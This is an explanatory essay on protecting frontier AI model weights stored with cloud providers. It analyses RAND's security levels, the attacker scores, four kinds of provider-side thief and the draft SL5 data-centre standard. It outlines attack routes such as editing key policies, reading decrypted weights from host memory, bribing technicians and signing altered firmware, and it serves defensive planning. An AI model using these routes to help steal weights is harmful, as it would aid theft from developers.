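# Cloud providers and the security of frontier AI model weights: trusted party or possible adversary?

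## What does it mean to trust a cloud provider with model weights?

A computer stores a large AI model as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and almost everything the model can do depends on them. Many developers of the strongest ("frontier") models keep their weights on machines rented from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

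A cloud provider guards model weights against thieves, but it also has better opportunities to take them than almost any thief. A developer writing a security plan has to decide how far to rely on the provider and how far to defend against it, and that decision determines which chips, keys and contracts the plan needs.

### Why a copy is enough

To build a frontier model, a rival needs training data, good algorithms and a great deal of computing power. RAND (2024), a report on securing model weights from the American policy research institute, cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights can skip training. He needs machines to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may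 reveal. These prices are old, but the large advantage of stealing a model over building one does not depend on the exact figures.

The thief also isn't bound by the developer's rules. Developers watch for misuse, block some requests and close accounts, largely through software around the model, and none of that software comes with the weights. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice the theft, and nobody can recall the copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

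Frontier weights fill terabytes, which RAND treats as an advantage for the defender because large transfers are easier to spot or block. That advantage shrinks if the thief works from inside the provider. A developer can monitor what leaves its own network, but it cannot monitor someone copying a disk in the provider's infrastructure beneath that network.

At present, the weights must be decrypted wherever the model runs, because the chip has to multiply the model's inputs by the weights' actual values. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) explains that it is not yet usable at the scale and speed that large models require.

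### The route from storage to accelerator

A developer that runs its own software on rented machines might encrypt the weights with a data key and put the encrypted file in the provider's storage service. The provider owns the disks and the building, and it runs the identity system that controls which accounts may fetch the file. This control matters less because the file is unreadable without the key, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept a lower level of security for it than for the machine that runs the model.

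In the usual arrangement, a key management service holds a master key, which locks the data key. When the model starts up, the host machine sends the service a request to unlock the data key, and the service checks the request against a policy. A good key service never reveals its master key, so an attacker instead needs permission to use it. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker who takes over the developer's AWS administrator account finds the encrypted weights, identifies the key that locks them, adds himself to the policy, and decrypts the weights without breaking any cipher.

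How much a developer has to trust its cloud provider depends partly on where the key service runs. Using the provider's own key service is the most convenient option, but it exposes the weights if the developer's account or the provider itself is compromised. The developer can instead run a key service on its own machine, perhaps with a different provider, but it must then build the service well and secure the connection. It can also run the key service inside the same protected hardware that runs the model, so that the key never leaves that hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this last arrangement. It is difficult to engineer, since some of today's protected environments have no permanent storage for keys.

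Once the host machine has the data key, it decrypts the weights into its main memory. The developer's software runs on top of the provider's physical server, firmware (the built-in code that starts and controls the hardware), and hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into many virtual ones). Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes an encrypted hosting product from the AI company, states that in an ordinary deployment the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory".

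The weights pass from main memory to the accelerators, the specialised chips (usually GPUs) that do the multiplication. Some of these chips can now encrypt and isolate what they hold. But an ordinary processor still launches the work, and *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, points out that this processor handles the weights too, so a design that protects only the GPU leaves them exposed before they reach it. The accelerators also have their own vulnerabilities, such as debugging features that dump the contents of memory. A frontier model normally spans many accelerators joined by fast links, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of those links outside their analysis. This is a considerable gap, because frontier models are the ones that most need protecting.

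Trusting a cloud provider with model weights means trusting its staff and administrative tools. The provider decides who enters the data center, and its support staff may have access to the machines. Even if they cannot log in to the developer's virtual machines, the provider can still shut those machines down, copy them or change their security settings through a set of administrative interfaces called the control plane.

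Some arrangements give the provider more than this. When a customer uses Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates both the machines and the software that runs the model. AWS (2026) has since added another service, Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic operates this service, and it processes customer data outside what AWS calls its security boundary. That does not by itself establish who owns the machines that hold the weights.

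### Trust boundaries and shared responsibility

"Trust" has more than one meaning in security. The glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, includes a definition close to everyday use, as the confidence one element has that another will behave as expected. Security engineers often use the word without implying confidence. In *What Is Security Engineering?*, Ross Anderson (2020) calls a component trusted if its failure can break the security policy, and trustworthy if it will not fail. By these definitions, he describes a National Security Agency employee seen selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat as trusted but not trustworthy.

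In Anderson's sense, a developer that keeps readable weights in ordinary cloud memory trusts the provider, even if it doubts the provider's honesty. The useful question is how much of the provider could fail or become hostile before the weights are stolen.

A trust boundary is the line between the parties a security design relies on and those it must withstand. *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries*, a post on the threat-modelling blog Shostack + Friends, observes that people use "boundary" for a conceptual location, for the policy that should hold there, and for the technical system that enforces it. For weights, the location might be the edge of a protected region of memory, the policy might be that nobody at the provider reads what is inside, and the system might be a chip that encrypts the region. The policy is easy to write, but unless a mechanism enforces it, the developer is still relying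 on the provider not to read the weights.

Cloud contracts divide security duties between provider and customer under a shared responsibility model, of which AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* is typical. AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, from the host operating system and virtualisation layer down to the physical security of the building. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers its own operating system and applications, firewall settings, encryption choices and access permissions. AWS handles all physical controls, and the customer inherits them.

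The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, extends the idea to AI systems and requires exactly one accountable party for each component. A developer that rents bare infrastructure is accountable for the operating system, the software that serves the model, the guardrails and the monitoring, while the provider is accountable for computing hardware, storage and networks. CoSAI leaves the consequences of a failure to contracts, regulation and each organisation's own policy.

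This division of responsibility is sensible among parties on the same side, and it prevents many disputes over blame after an accident, but it is not a threat model. If the provider is accountable for the hypervisor and someone at the provider uses it to read the weights, the framework identifies who should have prevented that but does nothing to stop it. A developer could meet all its obligations "in" the cloud and still lose the weights through the layers "of" the cloud, where it has no controls to set.

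### Four attackers who come through the provider

"The provider might steal the weights" can refer to at least four kinds of attacker who could reach the weights through a cloud company. A defence that works well against one may be useless against another. The invented cases below show how this happens.

A state intruder is a government hacking team that has broken into the provider's systems. A provider might vet its employees carefully, log everything they do, and never let one person work on a server alone. A foreign intelligence service could still break into its identity system, issue itself a login in the name of the developer's administrator, edit the key policy, and decrypt the weights, much as in the example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The controls on employees would not detect this, because no employee would have done anything wrong.

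Rogue staff are employees or contractors who act against the provider's rules. Suppose the provider responds to the break-in by hardening its identity system and monitoring its network for intruders. These defenses could still miss a technician, bribed by a foreign buyer, who attaches a probe to a server during a scheduled repair. His badge and work order are genuine, and nothing unusual crosses the network. RAND lists bribery, extortion and planting job candidates among the ways to steal weights, and the experts it interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. They were discussing insiders in general, but a hyperscaler has a great many of them.

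A cloud provider's management could also approve the theft. Two-person approval protects well against a lone technician, but poorly against executives who sell a rival model and want to see how the customer's works, because the executives choose the two people. They can also have their engineers write an altered hypervisor and sign it with the company's genuine signature, all without breaking an internal rule. The main restraints on the executives are contracts, criminal law, and the likely ruin of their cloud business if customers found out.

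Legal compulsion removes much of that restraint. A government can order the provider to hand over data or access, and may forbid it to tell the customer. A damages clause that would deter executives from stealing offers much less protection when their own country's law requires them to comply, even if they are honest and hate the order. Secrecy is also no longer a sign of guilt if the law requires it. RAND says that most of its analysis of state attackers assumes covert theft by a foreign nation. It warns that protecting weights will be significantly harder for organisations in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

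Conversely, a developer might escape one government's orders by moving its weights to a small provider in another country, only for a foreign hacking team to get through that provider's defences in a week. RAND notes that organisations gain a variety of protections simply by using modern platforms and cloud providers, so a developer that leaves a hyperscaler to avoid the hyperscaler's government has to replace those protections.

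Real cases would be less clear-cut. For example, an intelligence service that bribes a technician gets a rogue employee backed by a state's money and patience. The four threats are still worth separating, because any safeguard should be judged by which of them it stops.

### Three positions a developer can take

A developer can place one of three levels of trust in a cloud provider, depending on how much of the company the developer's design relies on.

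| Position | What the developer relies on | Provider-side attackers its own design must withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted provider | The whole company, including its staff and systems | None; the provider has the job of keeping out intruders and policing staff |
| Partly trusted provider | The company and its management, but not each employee or each system | State intruders and rogue staff |
| Untrusted provider | No part of the company | State intruders, rogue staff, management, and governments that compel the provider |

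A developer that accepts the shared responsibility model and adds no further safeguards is treating its cloud provider as a trusted party. Even if it chose well and read the provider's audits carefully, it has no second line of defence if the provider fails.

AWS's Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines, is a good example of what a partly trusted provider can offer. AWS states that nobody, at any level of privilege, can log in to the host machines or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of logged and audited commands, none of which reaches customer data. As a result, AWS engineers sometimes cannot diagnose a fault in place and have to reproduce it on separate hardware. This is AWS's description of its own design, though Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a third party has verified it. The design gives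 strong protection against a curious employee but weaker protection against AWS's management, which could presumably change it in the next version.

Cohere says customers of its encrypted hosting product need not trust the cloud provider or Cohere itself. Its threat model includes a malicious hypervisor and a privileged insider at the provider. The product relies on confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data isolated or encrypted while in use. These are Cohere's claims about its own product, and they concern customers' prompts and responses much more than model weights, but Cohere is unusually explicit about which parties customers do and don't have to trust.

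Even so, the customer still has to trust what Cohere lists as trusted components, which include the processor and GPU hardware, their firmware, an Intel service that checks the machine's identity, and the process that builds the software. In practice, calling the provider "untrusted" means that much of the trust has moved to chipmakers. Cohere also concedes that the design does not fully eliminate attacks by someone with deep physical access to the hardware. Such access is hard for a thief on the internet to get, but the cloud provider's management already controls the building, and a government that can compel the provider could gain access through a legal order.

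A developer can also take different positions at different steps of the route. For example, it can treat the provider's storage as untrusted by keeping only encrypted files there, and still use the provider's own key service under ordinary settings. An attacker who controls both services could then use the key service to decrypt the files, so against that attacker the developer is still relying on trust in the provider.

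## How do RAND's five security levels treat the cloud provider?

RAND's 2024 report on model weights defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest class of attacker each should stop. These definitions don't specify whether a cloud provider is a trusted party. Some of the detailed requirements make sense only if the developer relies on its provider, but others would rule out much of what an ordinary cloud provider does.

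### Attackers, vectors and scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion says 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and four had previously worked at such companies. The others were six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. RAND lists no separate category for cloud providers, though some interviewees may have worked for one.

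With the experts' help, RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. OC1 covers amateurs, and OC2 covers professional hackers who go after easy targets. OC3 covers criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee or a senior researcher. An OC4 operation is routine for a leading state agency and has roughly 100 experienced people, a year and up to $10 million. An OC5 operation has 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years and up to $1 billion, and even the most capable states run only a handful. Both kinds of state operation also have legal cover and the power to intercept communications.

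RAND then listed 38 ways to get at model weights, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories that run from unpatched software to military takeover. RAND included a vector if it found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that aren't public.

RAND scores each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. The score gives the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with SL1 security. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain.

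RAND used the scores to help decide which defences belong at each level. A defence against a vector goes into the lowest level whose class of attacker scores above 1 on that vector. For example, one vector is a vendor with access to the developer's information, which scores 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 from OC1 to OC5. The first score above 1 is at OC3, so defences against this vector belong at SL3, and a developer aiming for SL2 can leave them out. This threshold is fairly tolerant, since a level includes no dedicated defence against an attack with a one-in-six chance of helping the thief. RAND also adjusted the lists of defences over several rounds of consultation, so the scores don't fully determine them.

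### The provider at each level

At SL1, the developer relies on the cloud provider for physical security. The only such measure RAND lists at this level is keeping the weights mainly with standard cloud providers, whose data centres have guards and other barriers. RAND also thinks organisations at this stage should use established security products unmodified, because a home-made system is more likely to add vulnerabilities than remove them.

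At SL2, the developer must keep the weights in guarded data centres that admit only authorised people, and RAND counts any standard cloud provider's data centre as meeting this requirement. The developer must also encrypt the weights and hold the keys in a key management system, and RAND gives a Google product as an example. SL2 allows the developer to leave the encrypted weights, the keys and the machines with one company.

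SL2 does require the security team to review new vendors and suppliers. This helps a developer choose which provider to trust, but it doesn't protect the weights if the choice turns out badly. RAND also warns that SL2's threat model leaves out insiders, which it calls one of the biggest risks for a system at this level. RAND probably means the developer's own employees, but SL2 has no more protection against the provider's employees. A developer that stops at SL2 is therefore treating its provider as a trusted party.

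SL3 has to withstand insiders, and it is the first level at which RAND restricts the provider. RAND says a developer that stores weights in the cloud should use a network dedicated to sensitive data, "e.g., AWS GovCloud, not standard AWS". GovCloud is a separate part of AWS for government and other sensitive work. The devices that hold the weights or their keys must not be shared with other organisations, as cloud machines commonly are. These two rules keep other customers away from the weights but do little to keep AWS away, since it also runs GovCloud.

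A third rule at SL3 does concern the company that owns the site. Physical security should be handled by the developer or a high-end professional security service, "as opposed to by the building owner". A hyperscaler often owns its data centres and employs or hires the guards, so on a literal reading the guards that satisfy SL2 would fail SL3. But GovCloud would presumably fail too, and RAND recommends it in the same list. RAND may have been thinking of the landlord of an office block, or it may count a hyperscaler's guards as a professional service. The more lenient reading seems more likely, but only because the strict one would contradict RAND's own example.

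The access rules at SL3 raise the same difficulty. RAND says that no third-party service may have access to the weights, and it caps the number of people with each kind of access. For instance, only 20 people can make copies. But as Cohere noted, the provider can read the host machine's memory in an ordinary cloud deployment. If that counts as access, no ordinary cloud deployment can reach SL3. Since RAND allows cloud storage at this level, its caps must apply to the people the developer authorises, not to everyone at the provider who is technically able to read the weights.

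SL3 also calls for two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. Suppose a developer protects its weights with encrypted storage and a restricted software interface, both running on the provider's machines. A hacker who finds a bug in the interface still has to get past the encryption. But someone who controls the hypervisor could defeat both at once by reading the decrypted weights from memory, so the two amount to one layer against that attacker. RAND doesn't apply its test to the cloud provider in this way, but a developer that did would need at least one layer that holds even if the provider fails.

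The SL3 rule that most directly covers a cloud provider concerns the supply chain. It requires any supplier whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive material to have security as good as the developer's own. A provider could easily meet this requirement and still have managers who want the weights, because the rule addresses how well the provider keeps other people out.

At SL4, the weights must sit in a protected setup, which could be a single server or a whole data centre, with a few tightly managed connections to the outside. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service can't offer this, though "a more boutique service" might. The developer's hardware needs at least a room of its own.

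Hardware limits how fast data can leave that setup. RAND suggests letting out no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size each year. For a one-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes, so a thief would need twenty years to send out the whole file. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, which would cut the time to two years or less. A technician could still carry the weights out on a disk, so SL4 also includes guards, a ban on devices near the machines, and a rule that no one person or pair of people can reach the machines without further approval.

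At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the system's most critical points. It wants confidential computing, and the protected hardware must generate the key to the weights and never release it. Only audited, signed code may run on that hardware, and the code may output only the model's responses. The chip must also resist physical attack, which RAND said GPU versions of confidential computing did not do in 2024. In principle, this keeps the weights from anyone who controls the provider's software, including intruders, employees and executives, although real hardware has limits. RAND also wants source-code audits of all the hardware on these devices, and names network cards and GPUs as particularly large gaps.

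SL4 bars third parties from the weights and the protected setup, without exception. If a hyperscaler's repair crew counts as a third party, as it presumably does, the developer has to maintain the machines itself. The provider would still supply the building and electricity, but its staff would stay out of the room.

SL5 gives the developer two ways to isolate the weights. One is a network with no outside connection, where at most 50 gigabytes of data a month may leave, after review by several people. The other is a specialised device that holds the weights in a tamperproof enclosure and allows only inference and limited fine-tuning. RAND prefers the device, partly because "no individual or group of individuals" could access the weights in any other way. Such a group could include all of a cloud provider's managers and engineers.

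Another SL5 rule forbids any backup method for recovering keys, so that a provider can't recover one and hand it to a thief or a court. Some of the experts told RAND that even well-defended systems often give a few people in operations, legal departments or law enforcement emergency access to sensitive material, sometimes including all the relevant keys.

SL5 requires hardware and software to come from the developer itself or from "an extremely reliable source", so the developer relies on fewer outside companies but may still use trusted suppliers. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. A separate draft standard for SL5 has since addressed who may run the data centre.

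### Scores for the four provider-side attackers

RAND's attack vectors can be matched, some only loosely, to four provider-side threats: state intruders, rogue staff, hostile management and legal compulsion. RAND doesn't divide the threats this way itself, but the scores below are its own. The last column applies RAND's rule that a defence belongs at the first level where the score exceeds 1.

| Provider-side attacker | Closest vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Level by the rule |
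|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State intruder | Services and equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| State intruder | Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | SL3 |
| Rogue staff | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Rogue staff | Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Management | Organisational leverage attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
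| Management or legal compulsion | Organisationally approved access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | SL3 |

The match is closest for state intruders. RAND's examples of attacks through services and equipment include ChaosDB, which allowed the remote takeover of customers' accounts on Microsoft's Azure, and Storm-0558, in which attackers used a stolen key to forge logins to Outlook accounts. They also include the 2022 breach of Okta, which manages logins for other companies. The attackers entered through one of Okta's vendors and could then reach 366 of Okta's customers. A developer that vets its provider thoroughly could still lose data through a supplier it doesn't know about.

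A cloud provider supplies services and equipment, but it is also a vendor with access to information. RAND estimates that a criminal syndicate has a 60 to 80 percent chance of making progress through services and equipment, but only 20 to 40 percent through a vendor's access. Which vector applies determines whether the first defences appear at SL2 or SL3. RAND does not say which row a hyperscaler belongs in, and it seems to belong in both.

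Bribing staff scores 4 as early as OC3, and extortion has the same scores as bribery at every level. RAND explains that recruiting an insider is easier than most people imagine, because the recruiter can lie about his identity and aims. For example, he might tell an employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive that she is helping to expose one. Placing a trained agent in a job takes longer, and only states score above 1 for it. But many companies filter candidates in similar ways, so a state can train agents before it has picked a target. A hyperscaler would be an attractive target, since one job there might lead to several developers' weights.

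Organisational leverage means gaining a financial or legal hold over an organisation and using it to get access. RAND gives the example of an investor who promotes a partnership that requires the developer to use a partner's software. A hyperscaler that owned part of an AI developer and also hosted its weights would be well placed to try this. As a real case, RAND cites the US Justice Department's accusation that Huawei used its legitimate business with American companies to steal trade secrets.

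RAND has no separate attack vector for legal compulsion. The nearest is organisationally approved access, in which some or all of an organisation's leaders knowingly cooperate. RAND describes leaders who take payment, often in secret, but its only example is Carnivore, a wiretap tool that the FBI used with court authorisation to monitor internet traffic around 2000. The same score therefore covers bribery and lawful orders, although contracts and criminal law deter only bribery. In its introduction to supply chain attacks, RAND also notes that governments may legally require companies to undermine their own products, or may reach secret agreements with them.

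The vectors in RAND's human intelligence category, which covers bribery, placement, leverage and approved access, describe approaches to the developer's staff, so applying their scores to the provider's staff is an extrapolation. RAND also scored attacks on an imagined victim with only SL1 security, so the scores probably overstate an intruder's chances against a hyperscaler. For legal compulsion, they probably understate the attacker's chances, because a score includes the attacker's willingness to accept the costs and risks, and a government that issues an order under its own law runs no risk of arrest.

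The experts also disagreed most about the kinds of attack in this table. RAND reports that their opinions varied a great deal on supply chain attacks and human intelligence, but relatively little on ordinary hacking. Opinions also varied more for the two state classes than for weaker attackers. Each score is a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The table is therefore better evidence that provider-side attacks are feasible for states than of how feasible each one is.

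### From protector to suspect?

RAND's requirements for the cloud provider generally become stricter as the levels rise. At SL1, the provider guards the weights. It has to separate its customers at SL3, its standard product is no longer enough at SL4, and at SL5 it may have no access to the weights at all. These requirements don't show that RAND came to regard the provider as a possible thief.

A simpler explanation is that the provider stays honest and the attackers get stronger. An OC4 agency can break into a hyperscaler or bribe one of its technicians. A developer facing that agency needs a separate room, protected chips and a ban on outside repair crews even if the hyperscaler's executives are honest. To show that RAND suspects the executives, one would need a requirement that makes sense only if they are hostile.

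Two recommendations at SL4 come closest to treating the cloud provider as a possible adversary. RAND recommends that the developer vet its investors, in case one of them uses its position to weaken security. It also recommends that employees know how to report suspicious access outside the organisation, for instance to the FBI if a senior official is involved. Both recommendations treat people at the top of a company as potential attackers, but that company is the developer. The first covers a cloud provider only if it is also an investor.

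The provider is hard to place in RAND's classes of attacker. RAND acknowledges that attackers differ in money, expertise, staff and existing access, and that it combines these into a single scale. This simplification is reasonable for most attackers, since better-funded ones generally get further. A hyperscaler's management does not fit the scale well because it has more money and engineers than an OC4 operation and controls the building from the start, but lacks an intelligence service's legal cover. If a developer treats the provider as an insider at OC3, the matching defences run largely on machines that the provider controls. If the developer treats it as OC5, the developer needs a level of security that RAND thought unattainable.

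RAND does name other suppliers as adversaries. It describes Operation Rubicon, in which the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the devices it sold. This gave them classified information from dozens of countries over many decades. Preventing outsiders from breaking into the factory would not have protected the customers, because the company itself was the adversary. In each of RAND's cloud examples, by contrast, the provider is the victim of the attack.

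In practice, a developer that moves up RAND's levels goes from trusting its cloud provider to trusting it only partly. The protected hardware at SL4 and SL5 is meant to defend against states, though it might also stop hostile management at the provider. A developer that promises "SL3 security" has therefore said little about whether its provider's executives could take the weights, and it would need a separate promise to cover them.

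### When the state is the attacker's employer and the provider's government

RAND notes that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief, a caveat that matters more for cloud providers than its brief mention suggests. RAND lists it as one of several reasons the scores may be too low, but doesn't give separate scores for home governments or define a level designed to stop them.

Military takeover shows how much the assumption can matter. RAND scores it 1 for every class up to OC4 and only 2 for OC5, because although states have the people to do it, the costs are enormous and retaliation is likely. Yet RAND's main example is a home government's army. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. An army that has just seized its own country has little reason to fear the retaliation RAND cites to explain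 the low score.

Moving to a higher level does not solve the problem either, because the higher levels rely increasingly on the state. At SL4, RAND recommends help from counterintelligence agencies where possible, along with controls that match FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services. At SL5, it adds protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. This is sensible for an American developer worried about Chinese spies, but a developer worried about its own government would be asking for help from the government it wants to keep out.

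### What the 2026 report adds

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, July 2026) extends the framework from weights to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. It keeps the original levels and adds five "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5. A developer can choose a different level for each, such as the fourth for its weights and the second for its insights.

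The new report keeps the five classes of attacker, so it is still difficult to place a hyperscaler among them. Its main addition on suppliers is compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that few people or systems hold all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for supply chain checks from ISL3. To stop highly capable states, they expect a developer might need isolated facilities and a compartmentalised supply chain.

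A developer that applied this idea to the cloud might avoid keeping its weights, source code and internal messages with the same provider, because one intruder there could take both the model and the knowledge of how to build the next one. Separation would not fully protect that knowledge, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the weights themselves can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

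The experts in the new study rated human intelligence gathering as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers, whereas in 2024 RAND gave bribery a score of 1 for both amateurs and opportunistic professionals. The two results are compatible because the new study concerns techniques and RAND's scores concern weights. A person may be able to explain a useful technique in a short conversation, which is impossible with a terabyte of weights. A provider's support engineer who helps a developer fix a failing training run might learn a technique worth stealing without ever touching the weights.

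## Who may run the data centre under the draft SL5 standard?

The draft SL5 standard has detailed rules on how to build a data centre and who may enter it, but none on which company may own or run it. A hyperscaler could therefore run one, but it couldn't use an ordinary cloud region. The draft doesn't specify who would vet the hyperscaler's staff or certify its building.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started in March 2025. The group's members include security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and companies that rent out data centre space. The provisional acknowledgments name the security chief of Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company, and a former security chief of Google Cloud, but nobody identified as a current employee of AWS, Microsoft or Google.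 The group wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for US government systems. The catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as which doors need extra locks. An overlay fills in some of those blanks and adds guidance. Version 0.1 of the draft is dated March 2026, and the task force doesn't appear to have issued a later numbered version. This draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and later versions are supposed to add most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

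Frontier developers are still far from SL5. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This was her own impression, as nobody publishes such assessments, and it is now well over a year old. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls that a developer could put in place within six to twelve months. Much of the SL5 draft, by contrast, concerns buildings and chips that don't exist yet.

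### The attacker and the defences

The draft assumes an attacker from RAND's top class, OC5, with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. It is intended mainly for a developer close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a developer to earn more from using its models internally than from selling access to them. This is why they are willing to cut the models off from the internet, which would ruin a company that depends on income from its public chatbot.

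The draft SL5 standard includes insiders, compromised suppliers and physical break-ins among the threats it lists, so it covers state intruders and rogue staff at a cloud provider. It doesn't list legal compulsion or a provider whose managers want the weights, though one could stretch "supply chain compromise" to fit the latter. Read literally, "the world's most cyber-capable institutions" would include American intelligence agencies, but the draft calls on the American government for help, so the phrase evidently refers to foreign institutions.

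The SL5 network must be air-gapped from all outside networks. It can span several sites, including an office in San Francisco, over encrypted links. Within the network, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single facility as the standard requires. Hardware restricts how much data can leave an enclave, and anything over the limit must travel on encrypted disks. Only tested and signed software may run in an enclave, so a researcher can't open an interactive coding session there.

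Every machine on the network must be in a "Red Zone", which the developer or operator builds to a subset of ICD 705, the American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. The zone's walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, generally without windows. People enter through a vestibule with interlocking doors and leave wireless devices outside. Computers give off radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so the racks that process the weights need shielding that cuts the signals' power by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

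The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. People at SenL-5, the level for those entrusted with the weights, may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit.

The last major defence is the accelerator. Under the draft, data would pass through the host processor encrypted and be decrypted only inside the accelerator, after the accelerator had blocked the host's access. Even someone with full control of the host could not override the block. The accelerators would also have to encrypt their links to each other and resist physical tampering.

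No commercial accelerator yet meets all of these requirements, according to Thiergart and colleagues. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on protected hardware in the host processor for memory isolation, and commercial threat models leave out physical attacks. Current designs also do not stop an attacker from combining individually harmless operations. In a hypothetical case, one approved operation might copy some weights into the space for the model's answers, and another might send those answers out.

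### Operator, vetting and accreditation

NIST writes its controls for "the organization", meaning whoever applies them, and the draft SL5 standard keeps that wording. In the draft, the term usually seems to mean the developer, because the protected models are described as assets held by frontier labs. But if the developer rents the data centre from a hyperscaler, some of the duties could apply to either company.

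In NIST's catalogue, PS-7 covers the staff of outside providers and SA-9 covers outside services. The draft includes neither control, probably because it starts with measures that take longer to prepare than a contract. The omission does not amount to a ban. The plan is to base the full standard on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's level for cloud services that handle secret information, which suggests that the standard will not exclude cloud providers.

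The personnel controls require "the organization" to assign a sensitivity level to every position and screen the people who fill it. The acquisition controls extend these levels to outside developers of hardware and other critical components. Neither set of controls specifies who screens a hyperscaler's technicians. If the hyperscaler does, the main defence against its rogue staff depends on its own judgement of them. An AI developer could insist on doing the screening itself, but it would need the right to interview another company's employees, monitor them and bar them from the site.

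The draft names the Chief Security Officer or the Site Security Manager as the person who accredits the building, but doesn't specify whether that person works for the hyperscaler or the developer. A hyperscaler's security chief could certify the hyperscaler's own work. A developer's security chief would be more independent of the builder, but might be under pressure to approve a site the company urgently needs. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether any private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

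The supply chain controls are stricter about what the developer must know. They require it to keep an inventory of its suppliers, continuously assess their security and trustworthiness, and pass its requirements down through their subcontractors. A cloud provider would presumably count as a supplier. These rules could help a developer reject a bad provider or notice when a good one becomes careless. Like RAND's supplier rule at SL3, they offer little protection against the provider's own executives.

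The accelerator rules might offer that protection, because they are meant to hold even if the host is hostile. However, the draft also requires accelerators to accept firmware signed by their manufacturer. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators and rent them to AI developers. If the cloud provider also controls the signing key, its management could sign firmware that turns the protections off. The draft requires encryption devices from two different suppliers on the links between sites, but has no similar rule separating the accelerator maker from the building's operator.

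### An ordinary region and a dedicated site

The draft doesn't compare types of cloud site, but its rules have fairly clear consequences for a hyperscaler.

| Requirement | Ordinary cloud region | Dedicated site run by a hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|
| No outside network connections | Fails: customers and the provider's engineers connect from elsewhere | Engineers would work only from Red Zones on the closed network |
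| Each enclave in one facility | Fails if a job spreads over several sites | One facility must hold the whole job, or disks must travel between sites |
| ICD 705 construction | Fails: commercial buildings follow other rules | The provider would design it in from the start |
| SenL-5 staff, with two people present | Fails: the provider uses its own access rules | The provider would need a vetted local team or constant escorts |
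| Accelerators that deny host access | Fails with today's commercial chips | Fails too, until chipmakers supply better ones |

An ordinary region therefore couldn't comply just by adding guards and encryption. A hyperscaler might be able to put a Red Zone inside an existing building, since the draft allows areas outside the SL5 network in the same facility. The draft leaves undecided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and how far to separate the power, cooling and fire systems that serve different Red Zones. But it warns that developers cannot add such facilities at short notice. A hyperscaler would probably find it easier to start with an empty site.

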